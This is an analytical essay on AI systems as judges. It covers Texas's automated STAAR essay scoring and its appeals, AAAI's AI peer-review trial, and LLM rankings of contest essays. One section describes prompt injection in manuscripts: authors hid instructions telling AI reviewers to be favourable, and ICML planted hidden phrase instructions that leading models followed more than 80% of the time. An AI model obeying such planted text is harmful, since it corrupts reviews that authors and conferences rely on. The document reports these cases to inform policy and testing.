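The agency estimated that using only human scorers would cost an extra $15 million to $20 million a year, according to The Dallas Morning News' *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025). Parents and school districts can ask for a person to rescore an answer for $50, which the agency waives if the score changes. Rescoring can't lower a score. In 2025 Dallas submitted 5,420 tests, and 35% of them gained points. By late July, 28% of the roughly 21,600 tests submitted across the state had gained points. Students took more than 3 million reading tests in total.

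Rescoring would raise some scores even if the program marked essays as well as a person does, so these rates are less alarming than they sound. Suppose two equally good markers give the same score to 60% of essays, and the second gives a higher score to 20% and a lower score to 20%. If the lower scores don't count, having the second marker rescore randomly chosen essays raises 20% of the scores and lowers none. But districts choose essays whose scores look too low, so the share that rises should be above 20%.

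The results for third graders (about eight or nine years old) are harder to explain this way. Of about 450 third-grade tests that Dallas submitted, 85% gained points, and nearly 40% gained at least four points out of ten. Statewide, about 70% of the third-grade tests submitted rose. If essays were chosen at random and two markers were equally strict, the second marker would give the higher score no more than half the time. Either the districts were very good at spotting scores that were too low, or the program was too strict with these answers, or both.

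Several districts sued, partly over the automated scoring. In *Morath v. Pecos-Barstow-Toyah Independent School District* (2025), the Fifteenth Court of Appeals ruled against them. According to The Dallas Morning News, the chief justice said that rescoring shows whether the program and a person agreed, but not which was "right". This is fair for a single essay, since the right score is partly a matter of opinion. It is less convincing for a whole year group, where a consistent gap between the program and trained scorers would show that the program applies a different standard. According to the dissenting opinion, the districts had never had a chance to gather the information an expert would need to challenge the scoring.

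The answers that both the program and people scored may already provide better evidence. If the agency chose some of those answers at random, comparing the program's scores on them with people's scores would show how strict the program is, without the distortion that appeals introduce.

### AI reviews of 22,977 research papers

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) received nearly 29,000 papers for its 2026 conference, about twice as many as the year before (Verma, 2026, *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?*). The organisers responded with the first trial of AI reviews on all the papers at a major conference (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026, *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*). Each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review got one AI review and at least two human ones.

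The system examined a paper's story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance in separate stages. It could run code and search the web, and it criticised and revised its own draft. All the reviews together took less than a day to produce and cost less than $1 per paper, which OpenAI covered by donating credits. The reviews were labelled as AI-generated and contained no scores or recommendations, so the system worked more as a critic than as a judge.

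Authors, reviewers and committee members returned 5,834 survey responses, rating reviews on a scale from −2 to 2. They rated AI reviews better than human ones on six of nine measures, including finding technical errors (by 0.67 points) and raising new points (0.61). They rated AI reviews worse on the other three, as more likely to dwell on minor issues (by 0.38 points), contain technical errors (0.22) and make unhelpful suggestions (0.11). 53.9% of respondents found the AI reviews useful and 20.2% didn't.

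The survey was voluntary, and only 575 of the responses came from authors rating an AI review, so they cover at most 2.5% of the papers. Respondents also knew which reviews came from AI. Authors liked the AI reviews more than reviewers did, perhaps because they resented human reviews for coming with scores that could get a paper rejected. But disappointment over rejection can't be the whole explanation, since authors whose papers were accepted also rated the AI reviews as more thorough.

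The most common complaint about the AI reviews was that they misjudged a paper's novelty, significance and impact, which are the most subjective parts of a review. The system also did worse on significance in a separate test, in which the researchers had an LLM plant faults in published papers. The system caught 76% of the faults in correctness but only 45% of those in significance. Its careful design helped a lot. It caught 64% of all 783 planted faults, while a model given a single simple prompt caught 43%.

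Only 13.8% of reviewers and committee members said the AI review had changed their view of a paper, so the trial is a poor guide to what would happen if AI reviews decided which papers to accept.

### Do AI reviews beat the best human reviews?

*AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) compares AI reviews with 134 human reviews of 124 papers, written for a Harvard service that pays experts well to give authors detailed advice. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the same papers, and GPT-5.5 judged which review of each paper was better. It preferred the AI review every time. The share of claims that were incorrect was about a third as high in Claude's reviews as in the human ones.

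King and Worthington also recruited three former journal editors, because an LLM judge might favour another LLM's writing if the two have similar biases. According to Times Higher Education's *AI article review ‘better than humans at their best’*, the editors compared ten randomly chosen pairs of reviews and preferred the AI review 87% of the time, or 26 verdicts out of 30 if each editor judged all ten pairs. The preference is clear, but the sample was small, with only ten papers and three editors.

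King and Worthington describe two other comparisons, with mixed results. In one, covering 119 articles at *BMJ Open*, human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. In the other, covering 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal, two editors rated AI reviews higher than human ones on five of seven criteria, without knowing which were which. The models and journals differed, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

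The political scientist Musgrave, in *The Machine Starts*, thinks King and Worthington claim too much. A well-written review can still reach the wrong verdict on a paper, and they didn't measure whether papers improved after authors followed the advice. King and Worthington also warn that AI reviews could push research towards conventional ideas. Comparing individual reviews can't detect that risk, which would be greatest if every journal used the same model.

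### Rules for reviewers and traps for cheats

Conferences now have to deal with both official AI reviews and reviewers who use chatbots on their own. For its 2027 conference, AAAI will again provide AI reviews without ratings, and people will make all the decisions. Reviewers will see the AI review only after they have submitted their own, which should keep them from copying it or relying on it. All authors can read the AI review, but only those whose papers pass the first round can reply to it.

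Other conferences regulate how human reviewers use LLMs. ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews* allows limited help from AI, but reviewers who use it must disclose this and submit an original assessment written without it. ICML, another machine-learning conference, had two policies in 2026. One banned LLMs, and the other let reviewers use them to understand papers and polish their reviews. According to ICML, authors could insist on the ban for their own papers.

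ICML also set a trap for reviewers who had agreed to the ban. The organisers hid an instruction in every submitted paper, telling any LLM that read it to include two particular phrases in its review (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026, *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*). They drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so a reviewer would almost never use both by chance. The trap caught 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, by 506 people, and the conference rejected 497 papers connected to those reviewers.

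The true number of violations was probably higher, because the trap worked mainly on people who gave the whole file to a chatbot and pasted in the result, and it had been public knowledge for most of the review period. TecnoAndroid's *Peer review e intelligenza artificiale* reports that the publisher Frontiers surveyed about 1,600 researchers and found that more than half used AI when reviewing, and 59% of those used it to write their reports. The article also describes two Italian researchers who received two identical reviews of the same paper. The editor agreed to disregard both and look for new reviewers. In some studies that compare AI reviews with human ones, the "human" reviews may therefore be partly written by AI.

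In 2025 people found manuscripts in which authors had hidden instructions telling AI reviewers to be favourable. AAAI now treats this as an ethics violation, with penalties ranging from rejection to a ban of several years. Its *FAQ for the AI Assisted Peer Review Process Pilot Program* (2025) also says that AAAI tested its 2026 AI review system against such attacks, but gives no success rates.

In ICML's own tests, most leading models followed the hidden instruction more than 80% of the time. In the Wharton test, hidden instructions barely changed the marks that most leading models gave. These results may be compatible, because ICML's instruction was harmless, and a model might follow an instruction to include an odd phrase but not one to raise a mark. A security test that uses harmless instructions could therefore make a judge look much easier to corrupt than it is.

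### Picking the essays that readers liked

Contests allow a more direct test of taste because many readers have already voted. In *I’ve Solved Content Discovery! Conditions May Apply*, the blogger Philosophy Bear tested two Claude models, Haiku and Opus, on 57 essays from a contest run by the blog Astral Codex Ten, whose readers score the entries. Each model saw every essay in ten different pairs, shown first in five and second in the other five. It scored both essays in a pair from 0 to 10, so that it could compare each essay with another.

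The average of the two models' rankings correlated with the readers' ranking at 0.76. Five of the essays had been finalists, and the models placed four of them in their top five and the other 19th. Five essays chosen at random would include at least four finalists only about once in 16,000 tries.

The result is less certain to hold elsewhere. The sample contained none of the contest's winners, because each was too long or had been withdrawn. The contest was already over, so the models might have seen its results in training. Philosophy Bear thinks this unlikely, but proposes ruling it out by predicting the next contest's scores before anyone knows them.

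Philosophy Bear also changed the analysis along the way, adding Opus after getting good results from Haiku. Averaging the two raised the correlation. Later, while asking Opus to defend a low score, the author found that one file contained four essays. Fourteen files turned out to have similar faults, and the author reran most of them. Fixing the files was right, but people are more likely to look for errors behind disappointing results than pleasing ones, which can make a final figure look better than it should.

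A model can agree with these readers without judging essays well. When Philosophy Bear asked Opus to predict how Astral Codex Ten's readers would vote, rather than judge the essays' quality, the correlation was 0.82. Philosophy Bear suspects that this version was worse at recognising what an essay deserved. The readers' ranking was also a little unstable. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten estimated that one more rating of 1 out of 10 would have moved one essay down four places.

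Models also favor certain kinds of writing. Opus ranked essays with an unusual form higher than Haiku did. In an informal experiment without published counts, described in *What is good writing?*, the blogger jonasmoman tried the same prompt on other essays, mostly with Gemini and Claude models, and found that expressing a simple idea in formal notation reliably raised its score. In an anecdote from The Common Reader's *The 2026 Hyperstition Unslop AI fiction writing contest*, ChatGPT rated the contest's results very highly, while a critic who had just started reading them thought they were not especially good.

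All of these are best treated as case reports. Fifty-seven essays are enough to show that the models matched one group of readers, but they come from one contest with one audience. Even three successes in three contests would be consistent with a true success rate as low as 37%, since 0.37³ is about 5%. People are also more likely to write about a striking success than a dull failure.

Entrants in the Astral Codex Ten contest were also writing for human readers, but entrants in a contest Philosophy Bear has since announced will be writing for LLM judges. An entrant who has read that formal notation raises scores might add some, and the models' rankings could then match readers' preferences less well.

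### Who can appeal and who pays for mistakes

How much harm a mistake does depends on what happens after the verdict. At one Dallas high school, human rescoring moved seven students from failing the English exam to passing it, and some of them no longer had to take remedial English. The scores also affect schools' official ratings and, in some places, teachers' pay. At AAAI, people decide whether to accept a paper, so a bad AI review mostly wastes time unless it misleads them. If a website used an LLM to choose which essays to promote, a writer it passed over might never learn there was a decision to appeal.

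Even a formal right of appeal may not help everyone. The Dallas school's principal doubted that many parents would risk $50, so most students depended on the district to pay. Since December 2025, the state has automatically rescored long essays by students within one point of the next performance level (Texas Education Agency, 2026). This reduces the problem but won't help a student whose score is four points too low.

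Appeals also correct only the scores that are too low, because students don't appeal generous ones. Suppose a program scores 100 essays too low and another 100 too high. If students successfully appeal half of the low scores, 150 mistakes remain, two thirds of them in the students' favour. The number of successful appeals therefore can't show how often the program is wrong or whether it is too strict overall.

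### When a better judge and easier texts look the same

Suppose an AI judge agrees with teachers on 70% of pairs of essays that are close in quality and 95% of the rest. If half of the pairs are close, overall agreement is 82.5%. If only 35% are close the next year, perhaps because more year groups take part, agreement rises to about 86%, even though the judge hasn't changed. A company could report this as progress in good faith. Having the judge mark the same set of old essays each year would show whether it had improved.

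Texas had a similar problem with its first automated round. *STAAR test scores are low as we all knew they would be*, from the teachers' union Texas AFT, reports that roughly eight in ten written answers on one English exam scored zero that autumn, compared with about a quarter in the human-scored spring round. The state education agency replied that many autumn candidates were retaking a test they had failed. Because the scoring method and the students both changed, the two percentages can't show how much each contributed to the rise in zeros.

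In 2026 no third grader in Texas got full marks on the long written answer, according to *TEA releases STAAR results for grades 3-8*, from the teachers' association ATPE. The scoring program alone can't explain this, because people also score some of the answers and their scores stand, so they can't have given anyone full marks either.

Writers' efforts to adapt make comparisons over time even harder. ICML reports that about 4,500 papers received AI feedback, visible only to their authors, before its 2026 deadline. If authors fix the faults that AI can find, and do so before they submit, the faults that remain will be those an AI reviewer tends to miss. Its reviews will become less useful even if the papers improve and the system stays the same. Some respondents to the AAAI survey also worried that authors would write to please AI at the expense of the science. Either change would alter the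 papers that next year's system reviews.

A randomised experiment can avoid much of this confusion. NeurIPS designed one for 2026 in which chance decides whether a reviewer handles a paper without AI, with free use of an LLM, or with an LLM and structured guidance. Area chairs, the senior researchers who oversee reviewing, then assess the reviews without knowing which group they came from. Easy papers should fall about equally into the three groups, so a consistent difference between the groups would probably come from the AI. But the reviewers are volunteers who know that the organisers are recording everything they ask the LLM, so they may use it more carefully than reviewers working unobserved and close to a deadline.
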